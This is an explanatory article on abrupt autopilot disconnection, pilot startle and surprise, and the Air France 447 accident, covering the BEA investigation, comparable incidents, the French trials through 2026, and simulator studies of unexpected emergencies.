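# Startle, surprise and abrupt handback of control from flight automation

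## How an autopilot gives control back to the pilot

Airline pilots spend much of a flight monitoring the automation as it flies. Sometimes it stops because a sensor has failed or the aircraft has entered a condition the automation wasn't designed to handle, and the pilot must immediately fly by hand. A handback is any transfer of control from automation to a human, whether planned, announced or unnoticed. Disconnection is a narrower term for the moment an autopilot or autothrust stops acting on the aircraft, either on a pilot's command or through the system's own logic.

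Most autopilot disconnections are routine, as when a pilot presses a button on the control wheel before landing and flies the last part by hand. Abrupt disconnections are the dangerous ones. Landman (2019), in a doctoral thesis on startle and surprise in airline pilots, notes that loss of control in flight had become the largest category of fatal accidents on commercial jets. Not all of those accidents began with a handback. In most of them, she writes, the pilots had some time and opportunity to respond once they knew something was wrong, so their response mattered.

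### Autopilot, autothrust, flight director and trim

*Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes the equipment well. It is an advisory circular from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that explains to manufacturers how they can show that a design meets the law. A flight guidance system has up to three parts. The autopilot controls the aircraft in pitch (nose up or down), roll (banking) and typically yaw (nose left or right), through motors that move the control surfaces. Autothrust controls the engines. The flight director is a set of bars on the attitude display that shows a pilot who is flying by hand which pitch and roll to fly.

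The autopilot and autothrust work in modes, such as holding an altitude or following a radio beam down to the runway, and either can stop without the other. If the autothrust stops while the autopilot keeps holding altitude, the aircraft stays level but its speed drifts, which the altimeter does not show.

An aircraft has a trim system so that pilots don't have to press on the controls for hours. The system, which on an airliner usually adjusts the tailplane, sets the attitude the aircraft will keep when nobody is pushing. The autopilot normally trims as it flies, but sometimes it can't, because the automatic trim has failed or because ice on one wing or uneven fuel keeps rolling the aircraft to one side. The autopilot then has to hold the aircraft steady with a continuous force. The aircraft is out of trim and will pitch, roll or yaw as soon as the autopilot disconnects and that force goes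 away. Until then, the attitude display shows ordinary level flight.

### Stalls and the limits of the envelope

A wing makes lift by meeting the air at an angle, the angle of attack. This is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the horizon has nothing to do with it. An aircraft that is sinking fast with its nose level has a large angle of attack. The lift $L$ follows

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho V^2 S\, C_L$$

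where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ the airspeed, $S$ the wing area and $C_L$ a coefficient that rises with the angle of attack. In level flight, lift has to equal weight. An aircraft that loses 10% of its speed therefore needs a coefficient about 1.23 times as large (1 divided by 0.9 squared), and the nose has to come up to provide it.

This works only up to a critical angle, often near 15 degrees at low speed and less in fast, high cruise. Beyond that angle, the airflow separates from the top of the wing, lift falls and drag rises, which is called a stall. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose to reduce the angle of attack. Pulling back on the controls, the natural reaction in a falling aircraft, keeps the wing stalled.

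An autopilot set to hold altitude with too little thrust will raise the nose as the aircraft slows, bringing it towards a stall. The FAA acknowledges that some systems in service stay engaged until the aircraft has slowed to stall conditions. It also does not require an autopilot to handle unusual attitudes or other conditions outside the normal flight envelope (the range of speeds and altitudes the manufacturer specifies for ordinary operation) unless that is part of its intended function.

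Many newer airliners are fly-by-wire, which means the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, and the computers move the control surfaces according to a rule called the control law. They do this whether or not the autopilot is on. In the normal law of an Airbus, for instance, pulling the stick back commands a certain load factor (the g-force that the occupants feel), and the computers work out how much elevator that takes. They also enforce envelope protections, which keep the aircraft within set limits of angle of attack and bank however far the pilot moves the stick.

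The protections also depend on sensors. When the sensor data become unreliable, the computers switch to a degraded control law that drops some of the protections. A single burst of bad airspeed data can therefore disconnect the autopilot and remove some of the protections at the same time.

### Why an autopilot disconnects by itself

The most common explanation for a handback is bad sensor data. An airliner carries several sensors for each important quantity, and its computers compare them. If the readings disagree and the computers cannot establish which is right, the autopilot has no reliable data to fly by. In 2009, ice in the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 briefly disabled all three airspeed indications, along with the autopilot and autothrust, according to *Startle Reflex*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online encyclopedia of aviation safety.

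An autopilot can also run out of authority, because its motors have limited force and travel. It may reach that limit while holding up a wing against a growing load of ice. If it disconnects at that point, the pilot has to counter the full imbalance.

An autopilot's response to falling speed depends on its design. The FAA accepts systems that alert the crew and then disengage, systems that intervene to protect the speed, and systems that sound an alert and stay in the same mode. Two airliners in the same situation may therefore respond differently, so pilots need to know which kind of system they have. The FAA does not consider the ordinary stall warning sufficient, because it doesn't always come early enough for the crew to prevent an unacceptable loss of speed.

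An internal fault, such as the failure of a computer, power supply or motor, can make an autopilot disconnect automatically. The FAA also lists unusual accelerations among the causes.

Finally, a pilot can disconnect many autopilots by pushing hard enough on the controls, because regulators want pilots to be able to overpower the autopilot in an emergency. The FAA found 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of force at the column or wheel to be a suitable threshold on some aircraft types, outside the approach to landing. A gentle bump from a pilot climbing into the seat should not disconnect the autopilot.

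Each of these disconnections has a sensible reason. For example, an autopilot that kept following a false airspeed reading could fly a sound aircraft into a stall. The difficulty is the situation the pilot then has to take over.

### Four questions about any handback

Handbacks with the same technical cause can differ enormously for the person on the receiving end. Four questions capture most of the difference:

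1. Did an alert announce the handback?
2. How much warning came first?
3. What state was the aircraft in?
4. Did the crew learn why?

US rules require a light and a sound when an autopilot disconnects, and the sound must be distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. The FAA says this is because a pilot has to take manual control immediately. For autothrust, the rules require only a caution, which is a lower grade of alert. A mode change may only alter the lettering on a display, and the FAA concedes that this may not be compelling enough in busy moments. A silent withdrawal is a full or partial handback without any signal that the crew notices. This includes a handback shown only by text on a display that nobody reads.

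An alarm that sounds when the autopilot disconnects alerts the pilot to the handback but gives no advance warning. An earlier alert is often impossible when the disconnection is caused by rejected sensor data. When ice builds up slowly, there is time for one, and the FAA wants it to come early enough for the pilot to have hands on the controls and disconnect the autopilot deliberately before it disconnects itself.

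What the pilot must do after the autopilot disconnects depends on the state of the aircraft. In level cruise, in trim and at a good speed, the pilot may need to do almost nothing, but an aircraft that is slow, banked or out of trim needs the correct input within seconds. The disconnection can itself add a transient, a disturbance of the controls or flight path that neither the crew nor the weather caused. Regulators limit its size. The state of the remaining automation also matters, because an aircraft in a degraded control law responds differently and leaves less margin for error.

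Under FAA guidance, when autothrust engages by itself, the reason should be "clear and obvious" to the crew. The guidance on the autopilot's disconnection warning covers how distinct the sound should be and how long it should last, but has no similar provision about the reason for the disconnection. The same warning can follow a frozen probe or a deliberate press of the disconnect button, so a pilot who didn't press the button has to work out the cause while flying.

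An autopilot can disconnect suddenly and for no obvious reason even when the aircraft is in a good state, as an accident in northern Sweden shows. On the night of 8 January 2016, as SKYbrary summarises it, a Bombardier CRJ200 was in cruise when a faulty inertial reference unit (the sensor package that supplies attitude) put false indications on one of the two main flight displays, and so the autopilot disconnected. The other main display was working and agreed with the standby horizon, but the crew could only learn the reason for the disconnection by comparing instruments, which they did not do. They lost control, and the aircraft hit the ground 80 seconds after the false indications appeared.

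### Startle and surprise

SKYbrary lists that accident among those in which investigators or analysts considered startle a factor, and a briefing note on the site gives uncommanded autopilot disconnection as a typical trigger. Startle is a fast bodily and emotional reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance During Simulated* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as beginning with a reflexive blink and flinch, typically within 100 milliseconds. If the threat persists, a general stress response follows. Surprise is a slower response to an event that does not fit what a person expected, and it forces them to revise their understanding. Reframing means replacing the mistaken understanding with one that fits the evidence.

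Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. Landman's example of startle alone is a lightning strike during flight in a thunderstorm, when the pilots know there is lightning about but flinch anyway. A threat that develops slowly causes surprise and stress but not necessarily startle. An example would be an instrument whose reading drifts away from those of neighbouring instruments over several minutes, for no reason the crew can find.

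Chen and colleagues tried to produce startle and surprise separately in a flight simulator with 26 pilots. A lightning strike after a forecast of thunderstorms scored relatively high on startle and low on surprise, though not as low as they had hoped. A main display going black scored relatively low on startle and high on surprise, even though it failed suddenly.

People often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites an analysis of US incident reports from 1994 to 2013 that found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle. Only 37% of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise, so some of the pilots who wrote "startled" may well have been describing what psychologists call surprise.

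### The same problem in learned systems

Engineers can list most of the reasons a conventional autopilot disconnects, and the FAA expects them to analyse those cases and evaluate the transients, warnings and pilot workload in each. A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer, so nobody can draw up a complete list for it. Its limits lie where training examples were sparse, and it may exceed them without any sign. Designers can take the seemingly cautious step of adding a mechanism that detects edge cases, which are situations at or beyond the limits of the system's design or training, and hands them to a human.

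Suppose a system handles 999 situations out of 1,000 and hands over the one it is least able to handle. The person taking over never gets an easy case. If engineers improve the system until it hands over only one in 10,000, the remaining cases are probably even harder, and the person has had less practice. Landman describes the same pattern for automation in general. The situations it can't handle are typically unforeseen and complex, they require quick judgment, and they may come after long passive periods in which manual skill has eroded.

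Automation that disengages at its edge cases leaves the crew to take over at the hardest moments, but keeping it on whatever happens may hide a problem until nobody can recover. The FAA observes that a flight guidance system may help a crew considerably in conditions that degrade the system's performance, but may also mask those conditions from them. Designers therefore have to decide when the system should give control back, in what condition and with how much notice, and when it should keep flying.

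## The first minute after the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447

Shortly after 02:00 UTC on 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising over the Atlantic. Its airspeed readings dropped sharply, most likely because ice crystals had blocked the probes, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was flying level at a normal speed, and the probes cleared within about a minute. But the aircraft stalled and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

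The fullest account of those minutes is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents. The BEA waited almost two years for the flight recorders, which lay 3,900 metres underwater.

The captain had left for his rest period eight minutes earlier, so two copilots were at the controls. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on the type. The pilot monitoring, on the left, was 37 and had more than five times as many. The pilot flying had been uneasy about the storm zone ahead and wanted to climb from their cruising altitude of 35,000 feet, but the air was warmer than forecast, which kept the recommended maximum altitude at roughly 37,400 feet.

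### From level cruise to a stall

An airliner computes its airspeed from two pressures. A pitot probe, a forward-facing tube, measures the total pressure of the oncoming air, and a second sensor measures the static pressure of the surrounding air. When ice crystals fill the tube, the measured total pressure falls towards the static pressure and the computed speed drops sharply. The A330 has three such systems, and its flight control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. If the median drops by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers switch to a degraded control law. Engineers designed this check for icing of several probes at once, and it triggered the switch on flight 447.

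| Time (UTC) | Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects and the control law degrades. The aircraft rolls 8 degrees to the right within two seconds. The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:08 | 3 | The autothrust disconnects and the flight director bars vanish. |
| 2:10:10 | 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly, then again three seconds later. |
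| 2:10:16 | 11 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The speed on the left display becomes valid again, at 223 knots, after 29 seconds of false readings. |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds continuously for 54 seconds. |
| about 2:11:06 | 61 | All three speeds agree, at 185 knots. |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns to the cockpit. |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

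The pilot flying tried to correct the roll by moving the stick more or less from stop to stop. He also pulled back, and within ten seconds the nose had risen from about 2.5 degrees to 11. The aircraft began to climb and lose speed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but never enough to stop the climb.

Forty-four seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the situation was briefly much better. The roll was under control, the pitch was a little above 6 degrees and the angle of attack was just under 5. Two seconds later the continuous stall warning began. The pilot flying pushed the thrust levers fully forward and pulled back on the sidestick again. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, by which time its pitch and angle of attack had both reached 16 degrees. According to the BEA's analysis, once the warning had sounded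 for nine seconds, only a nose-down input could have brought the aircraft back inside its flight envelope, but the crew did not make one in time. When the captain returned to the cockpit, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up and its engines near full power.

### What the crew could see and hear

A red warning light and an alarm that sounds like a cavalry charge made the autopilot's disconnection hard to miss. The failure of the speed readings that caused it was much less conspicuous. The BEA concludes that the crew noticed the disconnection first and took about ten seconds to identify a problem with the speeds.

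The flight control computers had already detected a pattern typical of iced probes, but no message on the cockpit screens mentioned ice or unreliable airspeed. The central message screen listed only the consequences as systems dropped out. The monitoring pilot read out the loss of autothrust and the change of control law. Without the common cause, these looked like separate failures. The screen also displayed a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have suggested that the main danger was flying too fast, and a pilot who believes that will tend to raise the nose to slow down.

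The altimeter also read slightly low. On this version of the A330, the computers correct the static pressure by an amount that depends on Mach number, the speed relative to that of sound, so a falsely low Mach number produces a falsely low altitude. The right-hand display showed a loss of about 330 feet, and the pilot flying may also have seen a descent of some 600 feet a minute. He may therefore have started pulling back to regain height that the aircraft had not lost.

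An altitude alert came on once the aircraft had actually left its cruising altitude. It sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, 31 of them without a break. Either pilot could have silenced it by pressing the Master Warning button, which was unlit. At second 42, one of them instead pressed the Master Caution button beside it, which was lit. This may have been a reflex or an attempt to stop the noise.

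The monitoring pilot then tried to help by switching his colleague's display to another source of air data. The original source was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false reading. When the right-hand speed jumped back to its proper value, the arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead probably showed an acceleration, although the aircraft was slowing down. The system computes the arrow from recent changes in the measured speed and had just registered a large one.

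#### The flight director comes back

The flight director needs at least two valid sources of air data. Without them its bars disappear, but the system stays switched on, and the bars reappear automatically once the sources have agreed for about a second. The autopilot and autothrust come back only if a pilot presses a button. Two iced probes can give the same wrong speed, so the return of the bars does not prove that the data are correct.

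In the first 42 seconds, the flight director bars disappeared and returned four times. When they first returned, they guided the pilots toward the cruise altitude. From second 21, they followed a vertical-speed mode that engaged automatically, with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400. Neither pilot called out the mode change. The nose was so high at second 21 that the bars first indicated nose-down even with the 6,000-foot-a-minute target, but they then changed to nose-up. From second 42, the bars stayed visible for 53 seconds, through most of the continuous stall warning, and showed a slight nose-up order when that warning began.

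The pilot flying may have followed the flight director's pitch-up commands, but this is less certain than AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) implies. The flight recorder stored when the flight director bars were visible but not their positions, so investigators had to reconstruct the commands. They found that the aircraft's pitch after the stall warning stayed close to the commanded pitch and was slightly above it on average. The BEA says the pilot "likely" tried to follow the bars, perhaps believing that they would keep the aircraft at cruise level. The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires crews to switch the flight directors off so that they don't follow misleading commands.

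#### A stall warning that depended on the broken sensors

Under the degraded control law, an A330 lacks the protection that normally keeps it from stalling, and the crew has only an alarm, a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall". The alarm triggers above a certain angle of attack, and this threshold falls as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound. At Mach 0.8 the margin is only about 1.5 degrees, so a gust or a moderate pull on the sidestick will set it off.

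The angle of attack that triggers the stall warning depends on the Mach number, which is calculated from the probes' measurements. Between seconds 5 and 14, the angle of attack was high enough for the warning to sound continuously for about five seconds and then for two more. The crew heard it only twice, for about one second and half a second. The BEA believes that in between, all three Mach values were falsely low, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees and silenced the warning. The monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?"

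Later in the fall, the stall warning stopped because the system treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid below a measured 60 knots and turns the warning off to avoid false alarms. The designers evidently did not anticipate an aircraft descending almost flat with its nose up. About half a minute after the captain's return, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, which made the speeds valid again and immediately restarted the warning.

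### Why letting go of the stick would nearly have held altitude

When an autopilot disconnects it is tempting to imagine an aircraft about to fall out of the sky. The A330's degraded law keeps most of the pitch stability that the normal law provides. With the wings level, an aircraft's flight path bends according to

$$V\,\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = g\,(n - \cos\gamma)$$

where $V$ is the true airspeed, $\gamma$ the angle of climb, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $n$ the load factor, meaning lift divided by weight. The stick still commands $n$ in this degraded law, as it does in the normal one. A centred stick commands $n = 1$. In level flight $\cos\gamma$ is also 1, so the right-hand side is zero and the path stays straight. If a gust changes the load factor, the computers move the elevators to restore it, without needing to know the airspeed very well.

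The BEA checked this by simulating the accident flight from 2:10:00 to 2:10:54, when the aircraft was still within the range that flight tests had covered. Without the pilot's inputs, pitch and altitude would have changed little. The aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, because in this control law sideways stick movements drive the control surfaces directly and the flight computers do not hold the bank angle. The crew therefore needed to make only small corrections in roll and almost none in pitch.

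The same equation shows why pulling back on the stick was so harmful. At a cruise speed of about 237 metres per second, holding 1.2 g bends the flight path upwards by roughly half a degree every second, so after ten seconds the aircraft is climbing at nearly 4,000 feet a minute. In light turbulence, 1.2 g doesn't feel like much to someone sitting in the aircraft.

The flight control law also hindered the pilot later. As the aircraft slowed with the stick held back, the tailplane moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute to sustain the response he was commanding, and it stayed there until impact.

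### How much startle explains

The BEA attributes the excessive first inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", made worse by a lack of training in manual flight at high altitude and by the unfamiliar roll response. This is plausible, because the autopilot disconnected at night, in cloud, with the sound of ice crystals on the windscreen and a smell of ozone that the pilot flying did not seem to recognise, just as his vague worries about the storm zone had built up. But startle and surprise are different reactions, and it would be more exact to say that the alarm may have startled him and the situation surprised both pilots.

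But a startle lasts seconds and he kept pulling for most of the next minute. The report says openly that the persistence is not so easily understood. It offers several possible explanations:

- The crew's attention was on the roll, the speeds or the message screen, and nobody was watching the pitch.
- The pilot flying, more or less consciously, carried out the climb he had been wanting to make before the disconnection.
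- The aircraft was at the edge of the cloud layer and the clear sky above attracted him.
- Trying to make sense of the situation left too little mental capacity for flying.
- Turbulence disguised how the aircraft was responding to his inputs.

Investigators also examined how the pilot's seat was adjusted and whether his sideways stick movements tended to drag the stick back as well, but neither explained why he pulled back.

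Timing alone also shows that several of the misleading signals cannot fully explain the climb. The flight director bars were not visible from second 3 to second 12, when the pilot pulled the nose up most sharply, so they cannot have started the climb, though they may well have prolonged it. The false altitude loss of about 330 feet could explain why he first pulled up, but not why he was still doing so 2,000 feet higher.

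Fear of overspeed would explain more of what the pilot flying did. He reduced thrust shortly before the continuous stall warning. Fifty-one seconds after the warning began, he said "I have the impression we have speed", then moved the thrust levers to idle and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots learn to fear excessive speed, and the shaking of a stalling wing can feel like it. Between the thrust reduction and that remark, however, he applied full thrust, which makes no sense as a response to overspeed but is part of the usual response to a stall at low altitude. The BEA suggests that he may have been holding a pitch of about 12.5 degrees because he remembered it from the stall drill for take-off. If so, he was acting on two incompatible ideas of what was wrong, overspeed and a stall, and he may also have believed that an Airbus cannot stall.

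The first seconds of a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003 resembled those of flight 447. At least two probes iced up on an A330 at 36,000 feet, the autopilot disengaged and both pilots pulled up, one of them with the stick fully back. The nose rose by 8 degrees. The BEA treats this as another illustration of startle, and the handling was rough, with the load factor swinging between 1.96 g and slightly below zero. But when the stall warning sounded, these pilots pushed the nose down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. They accepted the warning as true and the crew of flight 447 did not, a difference that a reflex lasting a few seconds doesn't explain. The crew of flight 447 failed at reframing, which they had to attempt after the stall warning had already cut out twice.

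### Other crews in the same situation

Investigators studied thirteen other flights on which A330s or the closely related A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise.

| What happened | Flights out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnected by itself | 13 |
| The control law degraded for the rest of the flight | 12 |
| The autothrust disconnected | 10 |
| The stall warning sounded | 9 |
| The crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event | 7 |
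| The crew deliberately descended | 5 |
| The crew did not recognise the airspeed as unreliable | 4 |
| The crew applied the memorised actions for unreliable airspeed | 0 |
| The aircraft left its flight envelope | 0 |

All thirteen aircraft survived. Apart from the deliberate descents, their altitudes stayed within about 1,000 feet, although on one flight the speed readings were continuously invalid for 3 minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on flight 447. Ordinary crews could fly an aircraft in that state, so the handback alone was not enough to cause a crash.

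The zero in the row on memorised actions is more troubling. Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and pilots were supposed to know its first steps by heart. Going by the recordings and the crews' own accounts, nobody used it. The crews held a cruise attitude or descended a little, which works because the aircraft nearly holds level flight by itself. Two of the seven crews that re-engaged an autopilot did so while the indicated speeds agreed with each other but were wrong. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. In practice, the safety of the handback depended on crews doing little, rather than on their recognising the problem and following the procedure as intended.

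Including the TAM flight and flight 447, there was one loss in at least fifteen cases. The BEA knew of several others that it lacked the data to study, so the true rate could be much lower. Still, one loss in fifteen is alarming for a sensor fault that typically clears up within a minute or two. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* reported that the BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, blamed a crew "that had not understood the situation" but added that the same thing could have happened to a different crew. The thirteen flights support both claims.

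Training had not made the crew more likely to think of the procedure. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on doubtful airspeed in the 2008–2009 season, but the exercise produced no failure messages, while many appeared on the screen during the real event. Crews practised the emergency version at low altitude, where the obvious danger is hitting terrain. Under Air France's manual, it applied only when the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, and a crew in level cruise could easily decide that it didn't. If they skipped it, the airline's follow-on procedure contained no reminder to switch off the automatic systems, including the flight directors.

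### Recommendations and changes

The BEA made 41 recommendations. It issued ten of them in July 2011, soon after the recorders were recovered, including three on manual flying training, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011). The final report went further on surprise, calling for training that helps crews recognise and cope with unusual and unexpected developments in flight (Werfelman, *Expect the Unexpected*, 2012). Flying magazine also lists recommendations for better simulators, realistic exercises, improved instrument information and a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds.

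Surprise is hard to train for because pilots expect the exercises on the syllabus. Airspeed failures are particularly hard because they take so many forms. According to the report, no course could cover every combination of messages and speed changes. A crew can learn one version thoroughly and still fail to recognise another, which is roughly what happened on Air France 447.

Changing the displays avoids some of that difficulty. The report's recommendations on cockpit ergonomics followed an analysis of the message screen, the flight directors and the stall warning, and the facts of the accident suggest fairly simple repairs. The computers could display a message naming the suspected fault when they detect signs of iced probes. The flight director could stay off until a pilot asks for it, as the autopilot already does, or its bars could disappear whenever the stall warning sounds. Each of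 these changes has drawbacks. For example, pilots who briefly lose the bars in heavy weather may want them back without hunting for a button. But if the bars return by themselves in a new mode, part of the automation comes back without anyone requesting it, while the crew is still trying to understand the handback.

The Christian Science Monitor noted that airlines got improved probes only after the accident, despite earlier incidents with the old ones. The last chapter of the BEA's report describes changes already under way. Air France was making changes to equipment, maintenance and crew training, and the European regulator had begun work on certification and rules.

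### The trials

The French courts considered who was to blame, a question that accident investigators deliberately leave alone. In April 2023 a criminal court in Paris acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found them negligent and held them liable under civil law, but saw no certain causal link between their faults and the crash, as Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) recounts. Prosecutors had asked for the acquittal but then appealed against it. The second trial ran for eight weeks in the autumn of 2025.

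On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter and fined each the maximum €225,000. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", as translated in The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. According to the appeal court, that chain began years before the flight, when Airbus underestimated how serious the probe failures were and did not properly inform the airlines. The case against Air France, as summarised in Zougmore's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), was that it trained its pilots inadequately for probe icing and failed to inform them about the procedure. The two pilots were therefore unprepared when the probes froze, and reacted as unprepared people might. The court held the companies "solely and entirely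 responsible".

The companies have always denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. In their account, the accident began at 2:10:05 with a temporary fault that left the aircraft flyable, and the decisive errors were pulling back on the stick and failing to respond to the stall warning. The BEA's summary partly supports them, since five of the six events it lists concern what the crew did or failed to do. But the BEA says its report is not meant to apportion blame, and a list of final events explains little about why a crew was unprepared for them. According to TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447*, the SNPL, a French pilots' union and civil party to the case, argued from the start that technical, operational and organisational failures had combined.

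The defence can cite the other pitot-icing flights to argue that crews with no better preparation kept control, so this crew's actions made the difference. The prosecution can cite the flights before June 2009 as warnings that made the next failure foreseeable. Both inferences are sound, and they conflict only if a crash must have a single cause. The appeal court rejected that premise when it described the accident as a process in which faults had accumulated.

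Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Air France said it regretted the appeal court's decision. It acknowledged that a further appeal would prolong the proceedings for the families, but pointed out that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability, according to Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris, Airbus et Air France se*. The appeals will concern points of law rather than events in the cockpit. Lawyers quoted in CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* expected that the appeals could take years. News outlets had reported no ruling by early October 2026.

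## Simulator experiments on startled and surprised pilots

The Air France 447 investigators had to infer the pilots' state of mind from stick movements and a voice recording. In a simulator, researchers can present an emergency without warning, repeat it with a warning, and compare the pilot's responses. Several groups have done this with airline pilots, and some have also tested whether training helps.

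### How surprise leads to a wrong response

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines earlier research on perception, emotion and stress into a model of startle and surprise. The model centres on the frame, a structure of knowledge, learned from experience, about how a situation works, what will happen next and what to do. A pilot in cruise might have a frame in which the autopilot is holding the altitude and the next task is a radio call. The frame guides the pilot's attention and interpretation of each instrument reading. Frames help experts work quickly. For example, expert chess players can reproduce a position quickly and accurately, provided it makes sense as part of a game.

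In the fuller account in her thesis, Landman describes a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. The pilot perceives an event, such as an alarm, a lurch or an odd reading.
2. A fast and largely automatic appraisal follows. If the event is intense or seems threatening, the pilot startles, stress rises, and the pilot looks more closely at the source. The stress subsides after a false alarm and grows if the threat persists.
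3. The event either fits the pilot's current frame or conflicts with it. A small mismatch may go unnoticed, but above a certain threshold it causes surprise.
4. The surprised pilot starts a slower, more effortful appraisal. The pilot may dismiss the observation as a mistake, add some detail to the frame, or replace the frame altogether, which is reframing.
5. The pilot acts on whatever frame is now active. The action changes what the aircraft does and what the instruments show, and the cycle starts again.

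When a pilot is startled but not surprised, as when lightning strikes in a forecast thunderstorm, the process stops at the second step because the pilot's frame already explains the event. A baffling event takes the pilot to the fourth step, where people tend to avoid concluding that their whole understanding is wrong. The model therefore includes a second threshold that the pilot must cross before reframing.

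Stress interferes most with the fourth step. It reduces working memory capacity, makes it harder to switch between complex tasks, and draws attention away from the pilot's goals and towards whatever is most threatening. Stressed people also have trouble seeing how separate pieces of information relate, and they strongly prefer familiar, simple solutions. These effects make reframing harder. A pilot may even lose the old frame without finding a new one, and then react to each reading separately, without a plan. This can increase the stress further.

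Landman suggests that the crash of Flash Airlines flight 604 in 2004 was an example of failed reframing, although some investigating parties did not rule out other causes. The captain had begun a long climbing turn to the left, and the aircraft then rolled into a right bank too slowly for his sense of balance to detect. When the first officer told him they were turning right, he answered, "How turning right?" He seemed to accept the correction, but then rolled further to the right, and the aircraft went out of control. In Landman's reading, the captain noticed the mismatch but kept the frame of a left bank, and so misread the artificial horizon.

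Experience gives a pilot more frames to choose from, but the studies she reviews disagree on whether it helps. Some found that experienced pilots assessed unfamiliar problems better. Others found no effect or a slight disadvantage, perhaps because long experience of normal flights makes frames rigid. Fatigue probably raises both thresholds, and sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, may well do the same.

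### How long the effects last

The reflex itself ends very quickly, but the effects on thinking last much longer.

| Time after a startling stimulus | Effect |
|---|---|
| 10–20 milliseconds | The first measurable response |
| Up to about 100 milliseconds | Blink, grimace, raised shoulders, bent elbows and fingers |
| 1–3 seconds | Altered simple reactions |
| At least 30 seconds | Poorer performance by pilots on a tracking task |
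| 30–60 seconds | Altered processing of information |

The figures for simple reactions and information processing come from experiments by Richard Thackray and a colleague, summarised in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. The experiments compared how well people recovered from a startling noise and from a quieter one during a simulated air traffic control task. The tracking result also comes from Thackray's work, in the 1960s and 1970s.

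The stress response overlaps with the later effects. The brain triggers the release of adrenaline and noradrenaline, and later cortisol. Heart rate and breathing speed up, the pupils widen and the palms sweat. People differ in how fast they recover. The same review describes a laboratory experiment by Sternbach in which a loud sound disrupted students' key pressing. Students who were slow to press the keys properly again had larger rises in blood pressure, heart rate and skin conductance than those who recovered quickly.

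According to *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses*, the startle reflex goes off easily because reacting too often is better for survival than failing to react. A startle can trigger a movement the person had already prepared. The paper also acknowledges that researchers don't fully understand how startle affects thinking.

On flight 447, the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, which is within the longest of these periods. Lingering effects of startle could therefore have made the warning harder to understand. But Thackray's subjects were reacting to a noise with no further consequences, so these figures can't establish how long a pilot is impaired when the emergency continues.

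### Practised emergencies at unexpected moments

Airline pilots regularly practise for emergencies, usually knowing what is coming. In *The effectiveness of airline pilot training for abnormal events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) presented pilots with such emergencies without warning. The pilots had more difficulty recognising and handling an unexpected wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) than an expected one. Landman reports that in this experiment and a similar one, pilots took longer to respond to surprising events, and some responded exceptionally late. She calls the skills learned in predictable training "brittle", meaning that they transfer well to equally predictable tests but may fail in an emergency.

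Schroeder and colleagues (2014) led pilots to expect a different event, then used a sudden tailwind to stall the aircraft on final approach. The pilots had applied the recovery procedure many times before, but 78% of them made errors in it. The experiment had no comparison with an expected stall, so some of those errors might have occurred anyway.

Martin and colleagues (2016) studied startle by having pilots fly the same missed approach twice, breaking off the landing and climbing away each time. On one of the approaches, a fire alarm and a loud explosion went off unexpectedly. The pilots had to climb away with or without the noise, but a third of them started the climb late when they heard it. An airliner on a normal approach descends about 12 feet every second, so a delay of a few seconds matters close to the ground.

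#### Stall recovery with and without surprise

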